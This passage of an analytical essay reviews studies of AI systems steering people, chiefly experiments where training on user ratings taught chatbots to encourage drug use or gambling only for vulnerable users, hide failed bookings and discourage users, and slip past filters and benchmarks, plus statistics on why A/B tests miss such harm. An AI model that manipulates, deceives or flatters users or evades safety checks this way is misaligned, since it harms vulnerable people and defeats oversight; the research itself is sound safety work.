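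The people in the examples so far have been hypothetical or simulated. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could steer real people's choices by timing rewards. It used a task from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), in which a participant chooses 100 times between a left and a right square. After each choice, the participant sees either a smiley face (a reward worth one cent) or a sad face.

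Before each choice, the adversary, a computer program, decides whether each square carries a reward on that trial. The participant sees only the result for the square they choose. The adversary tries to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it can't simply give the target more rewards.

The researchers built the adversary in three steps:

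1. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choices. The data came from 484 people who had done the task without this adversary.
2. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning against this model of human choice. It received a reward whenever the model picked the target.
3. They ran the adversary on 157 new people. The network tracked each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used its running summary to decide where to put rewards next.

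The new participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. When the adversary was run against the model, the model chose the target 76% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. It typically began by rewarding the target on consecutive trials. Once the person was choosing the target regularly, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing it and so didn't see them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later. If the person started choosing the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated participants tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. After such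 a try, the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next trial, when they had just left it.

An auditor who counted the rewards assigned to each square would find 25 and 25 for every participant and conclude that the game favoured neither, because the influence was entirely in the timing. A count of the rewards people received would probably look lopsided, but that alone wouldn't reveal the cause, since anyone who prefers one square collects more rewards there. To find the tactic, an auditor would have to compare each reward with what that person had just done and was likely to do next. If an adversary steered half of the participants left and half right, pooling their choices would hide even the effect, because the two squares would be about equally popular overall.

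Dezfouli and his co-authors call this adversary closed-loop because it sees the person's choices, whereas an open-loop adversary must rely on what works for people in general. Simulations give a rough idea of how much the difference matters. Dan and Loewenstein fixed the whole schedule of rewards in advance and got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target 64% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues' closed-loop adversary got the same type of learner to choose the target 73% of the time. The methods also differed in other ways, so seeing the choices may not explain the whole gap.

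The second task tested an open-loop adversary on people. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common "go" shape (90% of trials) and not press it for the rare "no-go" shape. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It spread the no-go shapes across the task but put more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

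The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them with a trustee, played by a closed-loop adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously early on to win trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, played 155 participants and produced a smaller gap in earnings between the two sides, which shows that the same technique can serve a benign goal.

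This evidence is limited because choosing between squares for a cent is much simpler than anything people discuss with a chatbot, and participants had no reason to prefer either square beforehand. The squares task also measured influence rather than harm, since the target square paid as well overall as the other one. Only the trust game shows the adversary profiting at people's expense.

The adversary was also trained extensively against the model with the explicit goal of steering people. A chatbot that learns from ratings has no such goal, and the experiment doesn't show that it would discover these tactics on its own.

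Finally, the adversary learned its strategy from a model of people in general before it interacted with any participant. It responded to each person's choices but didn't revise its strategy for them, so it adapted to individuals without per-user optimisation. This is more worrying in one way, because a system could steer someone effectively from their first session. But steering depended on an accurate model. The adversary trained on human data got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the model of human choice to do so 58% of the time. People who differ greatly from the population model may therefore be harder to steer, at least until the system has learned about them individually.

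### Experiments since then

Dan and Loewenstein's task later became the basis of a competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) reports that the organisers paired each of 3,521 people with one of several algorithms, again with 25 rewards per side. Under one entry's simple rule, choosing the target produced rewards in a regular pattern, and choosing the other side suspended the pattern.

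In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated Dezfouli's method with language models instead of human participants. They trained a separate adversary for each model.

| Model | Chose the target before | Chose the target with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four were far easier to steer than people, because they settled on an option after an early reward and rarely tried the other again. But in the trust game, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the selfish adversary earned less than they did, while GPT-3.5 lost more to it than people had. These models are old, but the results are a reason to be cautious about using language models in place of people in tests of steering.

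No one seems to have run the reverse experiment, in which a language model steers people through this kind of feedback. In March 2026, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* still listed as future work how language models respond to strategic feedback and whether their biases transfer to people they advise.

The closest study is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 75 students in teams of three answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the next 15, it used a model of how trust rises and falls to decide when to give a wrong answer. When it gave one, it sided with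 the team's most accurate player so far if that player was also wrong.

Scores fell significantly for the 13 teams whose assistant used a neural network trained on human data. The fall was not significant (*p* = 0.12) for the 12 teams whose assistant used a simpler psychological model. Any assistant that gave more wrong answers would probably have lowered scores, so part of the fall may not be due to the timing of the wrong answers. But the neural-network version lowered scores significantly more than the simpler one, which suggests that a better model of people's trust made the attack more effective. Teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lost them points. The players also saw the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

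## Training on user feedback can confine harm to the users who reward it

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary to steer people, whereas training on ratings only pushes a chatbot towards replies that people rate well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough to produce manipulation. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave gameable feedback, meaning that a model could get positive ratings from them in ways that harmed them, such as telling a problem gambler that the next bet is a good idea.

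### Four simulated settings

The researchers chose four uses of chatbots in which they expected harmful replies to score well.

| Setting | Situation | Why a harmful reply could score well | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | The user wants approval for giving in | Encourage the behaviour |
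| Booking-assistance | A user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, and the booking tool fails | The user dislikes errors and can't see this one | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Users who do it enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users do it |
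| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | The user prefers answers that match their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations, so the chatbot couldn't do well by memorising replies. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The current model replied in a new batch of conversations, each lasting one or two turns.
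2. A second language model, which had instructions about what the user wanted, rated each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. Training made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which is the kind of data that companies get from users.

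The updated model then started the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. It rarely behaved harmfully at first, except in some action-advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it became harmful in all four settings. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling the pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

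In these first runs, every user gave gameable feedback, and some details of the setup made harm easier to learn than it would be in practice. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot was told in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. Williams and colleagues also concede that harmful acts reliably made users happier in action-advice, which is unrealistic.

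### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people who seek help with an addiction would rate honest advice higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy-talk with a mix of gameable users and others. The chatbot received notes on each user's job, problem, history and character, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The instructions to the rating model also differed between the two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

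Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the vast majority appropriately. The effect hardly weakened as the share of gameable users fell.

Changing only the description of a user's character was enough to change the advice given by a model trained with 10% gameable users. The user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, asked whether to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When the researchers instead described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model suggested exercise or meditation.

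Some invented numbers show why the reward favours this split. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement at 8 and caution at 3, and that everyone else does the reverse. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

- caution for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 = 3.10
- encouragement for gameable users and caution for the rest: 8.00

The split raises the average by only 0.10, which a company might not notice. But it gains five points in every conversation with a gameable user and loses nothing elsewhere, so the reward does not discourage it. At a service with 100 million users, 2% is two million people, who could provide plenty of examples to learn from.

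Treating users differently raises the expected rating only if the model can tell them apart. In this example, encouraging a user who is gameable with probability *p* changes the expected rating by 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Without any information about who is gameable, the model would get the highest expected rating by being cautious with everyone.

"Gullible" is an unusually direct clue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, this time with half of the users gameable:

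- **No notes, but a revealing message.** The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- **No notes and a message that revealed little.** The model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- **Identical openings.** The model could identify gameable users only from how they answered. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
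- **Favourite colour.** The notes on gameable users mentioned red things, such as a lucky armband, and the notes on the others mentioned blue things. The model again learned faster than with the "gullible" notes.

The learning may have been faster because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. These checks show that the effect doesn't depend on telling the model who is vulnerable. But half of the users in these runs were gameable, so the checks don't show that a model could use subtle clues to find gameable users when they make up only 2% of all users.

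Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one, triggered by a description of the user. In the colour experiment, the trigger was unrelated to vulnerability. The researchers add that a user could, even by accident, train a model through feedback to behave harmfully only towards people with that user's profile.

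### Benchmarks that the harmful models passed

The researchers ran the trained models on three public benchmarks. One measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like or to have written the work. The third measures how often the model completes sentences with toxic text.

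Training often had no effect on these scores, even when every user in training was gameable. For the therapy-talk model, the difference from the original model disappeared when 2% of training users were gameable.

The benchmarks may miss the harmful behaviour for two reasons, which the experiment doesn't fully separate. One is that the benchmark prompts contain no notes about a gameable user, so nothing triggers the behaviour. The other is that the benchmarks test different behaviour. A model can be honest about quiz answers and still encourage someone to gamble, and models trained only on gameable users were never rewarded for withholding the behaviour from anyone. Adding a gameable user's notes to every benchmark prompt would help show how much the missing trigger matters.

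A smaller check tested this more directly by keeping the question the same. When a user with no notes asked whether to try methamphetamine, the trained model strongly advised against it. When the researchers added two character traits typical of gameable users to the notes, it recommended the drug. The model would have passed a safety test that asked the question without those notes.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it made the model look safer on the benchmarks. A company that relied on those scores might conclude that the safety training had worked.

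Reading the model's reasoning could have revealed the problem. When the researchers told a trained model to write its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the model advised against methamphetamine in only one of 20 attempts, even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill this user.

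### Filters that led to subtler steering

Another remedy is to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the filter. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

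In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket but might never suspect that the question about the weather concealed a failed booking. The filter missed this tactic even though its input included the failed booking and explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive.

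In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline cases that remained. If slightly worse advice consistently gets slightly better ratings, a model can apparently extend that pattern to advice much worse than any it trained on.

The same kind of reviewer could also check a finished model, and it was good at recognising open encouragement of drug use. But it would have to read conversations like those from training, because others might not contain the trigger. Outside testers usually don't have access to such conversations.

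### Do the results hold for other models?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come closest to a replication in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of the settings, leaving out booking-assistance. Half the users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful replies became for gameable users than for everyone else.

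Selective harm appeared again, but the amount varied by model and setting. Larger models showed less of it in therapy-talk (rank correlation with model size of −0.84) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). A correlation of −1 would mean that selective harm fell with every increase in model size.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Calling the chatbot a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy-talk only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to explicit warning signs, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones, such as a message that seeks approval. This fits the earlier finding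 that models learned to exploit favourite colours faster than gullibility.

The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several of the model's replies to the same prompt, so it reinforces only behaviour the model already shows fairly often. Williams and colleagues used KTO on the extremes from a large pool of conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter training. With GRPO, safety training gave some protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models.

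Most of the seven safety measures that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted the harm well in action-advice (a correlation of −0.87 between a safer score and selective harm) but not in therapy-talk. The models' behaviour before training was also a poor predictor. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no difference between the two groups of users before training, but afterwards showed a larger difference than the two smallest models in its family.

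These models are old and fairly small, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2% experiment on a leading model from 2026. But newer models can adjust manipulation to the person. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash, act as a company's customer assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and the assistant cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

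Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was not an issue did. Because the manipulation came from an instruction, the study shows that recent models can exploit what a user discloses, but not that training on ratings would teach them to.

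### What simulated ratings leave open

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because deploying such models to real people would raise ethical problems. They chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people would reward harmful advice. They argue that the exact share matters little if some minority would, since the model can find that minority. That seems right about the incentive, but real people give ratings less often and less consistently than a language model instructed to play a user who wants approval. If vulnerable people usually leave no rating, the model being trained has less to learn from.

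All users in the experiment shared one model. The result is therefore relevant to current chatbots, which combine a shared model with personal memories, but the experiment didn't test per-user optimisation in the strict sense. Williams and colleagues expect separate weights for each user to make the problem worse. Such a system would not need to detect which users are gameable, because each person's ratings would change only that person's model. But each model would also have far fewer ratings to learn from.

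The theory that longer horizons create stronger incentives to influence users remains untested here. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two turns.

### Two chatbots trained on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase was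 from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

The version with the larger weight scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and both versions scored lower on safety. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the trained models began to say goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. The predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped.

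This result confirms with real people that training on approval can reward something other than good answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially easy to influence. But Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. A cheerful goodbye is also much less serious than encouraging drug use.

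OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, each change in the update, including a new reward based on users' ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new reward probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual tests of the update had looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers who had doubts were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began the full rollback on Monday. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to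 let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

Here, OpenAI changed one model for everyone rather than adapting it to each user, and it has reported no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was also easier to catch than the behaviour in the 2% experiment would be, because it was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. If a model misbehaved only with a few users, most testers and customers would see no problem to report.

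## How an average can hide harm to a minority

Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly better for most people and much worse for a few. If the gains and losses cancel out, an A/B test would find no effect even with millions of users. Statisticians have studied this problem mainly in medicine and social policy, where a drug or programme that helps on average may still hurt some people.

### Two potential outcomes, only one observed

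An outcome such as whether a user is sleeping well a month after an update can be coded as 1 for good and 0 for bad. Each user has two potential outcomes, *Y*(0) with the old version and *Y*(1) with the new one. The individual effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). It is 1 if the user does well only with the new version, −1 if the user does well only with the old one, and 0 if the version makes no difference.

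The average treatment effect is the mean of these individual effects, E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]. The fraction negatively affected, or FNA, is the share of people whose individual effect is −1:

FNA = P(*Y*(0) = 1 and *Y*(1) = 0).

The average effect equals the share of people who benefit minus the share who are harmed (the FNA). It is therefore zero if nothing changes for anyone, but also if 20% of users gain and 20% lose.

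An A/B test gives each user one version, so it doesn't show how that user would have done with the other. Giving the same user each version in turn doesn't fully solve this, because the user will have changed by the time they try the second version, and so will a system with memory. Random assignment solves the problem for averages, since each group's mean is a good estimate of the average outcome if everyone used that version. But it doesn't show how each person's outcome with one version would compare with their outcome with the other.

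Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that, for this reason, even a perfect randomised experiment with unlimited data can't in general identify the FNA. The exception is when people's recorded traits make the outcome certain under one of the versions. For example, if nobody slept well with the old version, the new one can't have changed anyone's sleep from good to bad. Otherwise, the data only give a range for the FNA.

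### When half of users click either way

Let *μ*₀ be the share of users who do well with the old version and *μ*₁ the share who do well with the new one. If nothing else is known about the users, the range is

max(*μ*₀ − *μ*₁, 0) ≤ FNA ≤ min(*μ*₀, 1 − *μ*₁).

The lower bound is the drop in the share of users who do well. If that share falls from 60% to 50%, at least 10% of users must have gone from doing well to doing badly. The upper bound is the smaller of two groups, users who do well with the old version and users who do badly with the new one, because every harmed user belongs to both.

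Kallus gives the example of an A/B test in which half of users click under each version. The share of users harmed by the change could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users stop clicking and the other half start.

The true figure depends on the correlation *ρ* between people's two potential outcomes. In this example, a formula from *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reduces to FNA = 0.25 × (1 − *ρ*). Wu and colleagues argue that experts can often narrow the range of *ρ*. In medicine it is usually positive, because a healthier patient tends to do better with or without the drug. Ruling out a negative correlation halves the upper bound to 25%. If *ρ* is also at most 0.6, at least 10% of users were harmed, even though the average effect is zero.

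Assuming a positive correlation is less safe for a chatbot that may start to steer people, because users who follow its advice closely may do best while the advice is good and worst once it turns bad.

### How recorded traits narrow the range

Traits such as age or past behaviour can narrow the range. Let *X* stand for a user's recorded traits, and let *μ*₀(*X*) and *μ*₁(*X*) be the shares who do well among users with those traits. The bounds are then

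- lower: E[max(*μ*₀(*X*) − *μ*₁(*X*), 0)]
- upper: E[min(*μ*₀(*X*), 1 − *μ*₁(*X*))]

In other words, the analyst works out both bounds for each group and then averages them over the groups.

Suppose an update raises the share doing well from 0.50 to 0.53 among 90% of users and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.23 among the other 10%.

| Users | Old version | New version | Least possible share harmed | Greatest possible share harmed |
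|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0% | 47% |
| Minority (10%) | 0.50 | 0.23 | 27% | 50% |
| Everyone, groups known | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 47.3% |
| Everyone, groups unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% |

The average effect is zero because the majority's gain (0.9 × 0.03) equals the minority's loss (0.1 × 0.27). An analyst who can't tell the groups apart would find no evidence of harm, however many users took part. Knowing the groups would let the analyst prove that the update harmed at least 2.7% of all users, and about 46 minority users on each version would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the minority's loss. But this knowledge would barely change the upper bound on the share of users harmed, so it would do little to rule out harm.

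The trait has to match the minority closely. If 10% of users have the trait but only half of those users belong to the minority, the lower bound drops from 2.7% to 1.2%. With an unrelated trait, such as phone model, the bound drops to zero.

Kallus applied the method to a French randomised trial of counselling for unemployed people, to estimate the effect of replacing private counsellors with public ones. The change raised the estimated share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points. The lower bound on the share harmed was zero until the analysis included traits such as age, education and work experience, which raised it above zero. The change would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

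A company testing a chatbot can easily group users by country or device, but those traits may not separate the harmed users from the rest. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which 2% of users were gameable, whether a user received harmful advice depended on the notes about that user's character. To find such a minority, an analyst would need to group people by their user histories, the same information that the chatbot uses to treat them differently.

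The FNA also counts only net harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through something else it changes. For example, a memory feature might improve a chatbot's advice but also keep people up later talking to it. If the two effects cancel out for everyone, the FNA is zero, even though the late nights still do harm that the company could prevent. Here too, data can only bound how much harm each effect does.

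### What 1,000 test cases would show

Even when gains and losses don't cancel out, harm to a small group barely changes an average. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 80% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, but in only 5% of conversations with the other 98%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%. In 1,000 conversations with randomly chosen users, a tester would expect 65 harmful ones, compared with 50 if the rate were 5% for everyone.

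If the tester compares this with 1,000 conversations on an older version whose rate is 5% for everyone, chance alone often shifts the difference by ten conversations or more, so a standard significance test would detect the increase only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,800 conversations per version.

About 20 of the 1,000 conversations would be with vulnerable users, and about 16 of those would be harmful, compared with one at the usual rate. A tester who could pick out those 20 would notice the problem immediately. But if the test uses prompts with no user history, it may include no vulnerable users. In that case, the expected rate of harmful conversations stays at 50 per 1,000 even if the tester adds more prompts.

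Large A/B tests can detect much smaller changes. If only 0.2% of users were vulnerable, the overall rate would rise by 0.15 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take about 340,000 conversations per version. A large chatbot company could collect that many, but it would have to measure harm directly instead of relying on ratings or time spent. The overall rate wouldn't show whether the harm was spread across everyone or concentrated in a few people. In the example with 2% vulnerable users, the overall increase would disappear if the rate for everyone else fell from 5% to about 3.5%.

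### When a test finds no harm

Tests for rare and serious harms often find none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that this proves little. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so seeing no harm in *n* trials does not rule out a rate of up to about 3/*n*. After a thousand harmless conversations, the harm rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations.

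*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. It needs a sample of more than about 30, but the exact formula works for smaller samples. If none of the 20 vulnerable users in a sample of 1,000 came to harm, the harm rate among vulnerable users could still be as high as 14%. To lower this limit to 0.3%, a tester would need about 1,000 vulnerable users, which would take a random sample of about 50,000 users.

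*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI systems. It proves that for any fixed scoring rule and maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Below that rate, developers need evidence other than benchmarks. The proof assumes roughly independent trials, so methods that adapt as they search for failures might do better.

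Another option is to make rare failures easier to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that testers usually take only one or a few replies to each prompt, and reports that significantly more prompts produced at least one harmful reply when sampled repeatedly. It proposes importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the difference to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This helps with rare replies to a given input, but a personalised chatbot's input includes the user's history, so testers would also have to choose the right histories.

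### Counting replies and counting people

A harm rate per reply doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose a million users each receive 100 replies a month and 0.1% of all replies are harmful. These 100,000 harmful replies could go to 100,000 people, one each, or 1,000 people could receive nothing but harmful replies.

The 3/*n* rule also depends on whether *n* counts people or conversations. If 100 people have ten harmless conversations each, there are 1,000 conversations, but each person's conversations share the same history, so they aren't independent. For estimating the share of users affected, *n* is 100, so up to 3% of users could still be having harmful conversations.

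An average over replies also gives the most weight to the heaviest users. Someone who sends 500 messages counts 50 times as much as someone who sends 10. If people who get bad replies from a chatbot use it less, they count for less in its score.

### A different treatment for every user

An ordinary A/B test assumes that everyone in a group gets the same treatment. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018), a paper on testing at Snap, includes the formal assumption that there is "only one version of treatment and control". Per-user learning fits this assumption poorly. In the earlier example of two users with opposite tastes, learning gives one nearly constant agreement and the other nearly constant candour. An A/B test would put both in the group with learning switched on and average their outcomes.

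Because assignment is still random, the result measures the average effect of switching on learning, given the versions that learning produced during the test. But it doesn't measure the effect of any one version, or of the versions the same people would have after another six months.

Per-user learning also makes individual harm harder to define. Thompson sampling makes random choices, so the same person could end up with a different chatbot if the test ran again. That person's *Y*(1) therefore depends partly on luck instead of being one fixed outcome.

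Xie and colleagues also list the assumption that one user's treatment doesn't affect another user's outcome. This can fail when users share learned settings, as in Yahoo's news system, where one visitor's clicks changed what similar visitors saw. Such a system would also have less to learn from in a small test than in a full release, so it might behave differently once released.

### Patterns between people and within a person

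Researchers without a randomised experiment often compare different people, for example by asking whether heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. Such a comparison may not show what happens to an individual whose use increases. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses typing as an example. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

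Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets, none involving AI, in which the same people had provided many measurements over time. In one, 78 adults, 43 of whom had anxiety or depression, rated their feelings and behaviour four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated correlations both across people at one moment and within each person over time.

Average levels across people and within a person mostly matched, with no significant difference for 14 of 15 variables, but the average correlations matched in only four of nine comparisons. Fear and avoidance of activities had an average correlation of 0.46 across people but 0.23 within a person, with a standard deviation of 0.23 from one person to the next. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that the correlation was negative for a few people, who seemed more likely to approach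 a situation when they were afraid.

In the main result, correlations varied two to four times as much within individuals as between groups. This ratio probably exaggerates the problem, because the "groups" were the same people at different moments and were therefore bound to be similar. The wide differences between individuals are better evidence. They suggest that a weak link between chatbot use and loneliness across a population could combine a strong link for some people with no link, or the opposite link, for others.

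### When the average is the right guide

An average is often the right basis for a decision. Suppose that, out of every 100 patients, a drug saves 30 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. If nobody can tell in advance which patients the drug will save and which it will kill, giving it to everyone saves a net 20 lives. Under a rule that treats killing a patient as more than three times as bad as failing to save one, doctors would withhold the drug, and 20 more of every 100 patients would die.

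Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient would have done better without the treatment. Interventionist harm occurs when patients with the same known features do worse on average with it. Policies that give extra weight to avoiding counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. Usually no one can check such a policy afterwards, because the patients who would have done better without the treatment remain unknown. Sarvet and Stensrud endorse neither definition.

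Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller argued that averages can miss harm that a counterfactual analysis would find. In their invented example, a drug lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points in a randomised trial. But when they added data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, they calculated that it would kill 21% of men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that averages reveal the same harm if the analyst uses the same data. The drug lowered the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would have chosen it and raised it by the same amount among men who would not. They proved that, for the kinds of data in the dispute, the counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is harmful overall or in one of these measurable groups.

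Kallus's lower bound has the same property, since it is above zero only if some recorded group does worse on average. So in practice, both sides need to record the right traits. They still disagree about how much weight to give to harm that the data can't rule out.

For many chatbot updates, such as one that makes replies faster, the average is probably enough. An average can also reflect severe harm if the outcome measure, unlike a thumbs-down, weights severe harm much more heavily than mild annoyance.

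### What subgroup analysis and tail measures recover

In the example with a 10% minority, a company that used subgroup analysis to identify the minority could keep the old version for them and give everyone else the new one. The share of users doing well would then rise from 50% to 52.7% instead of staying the same.

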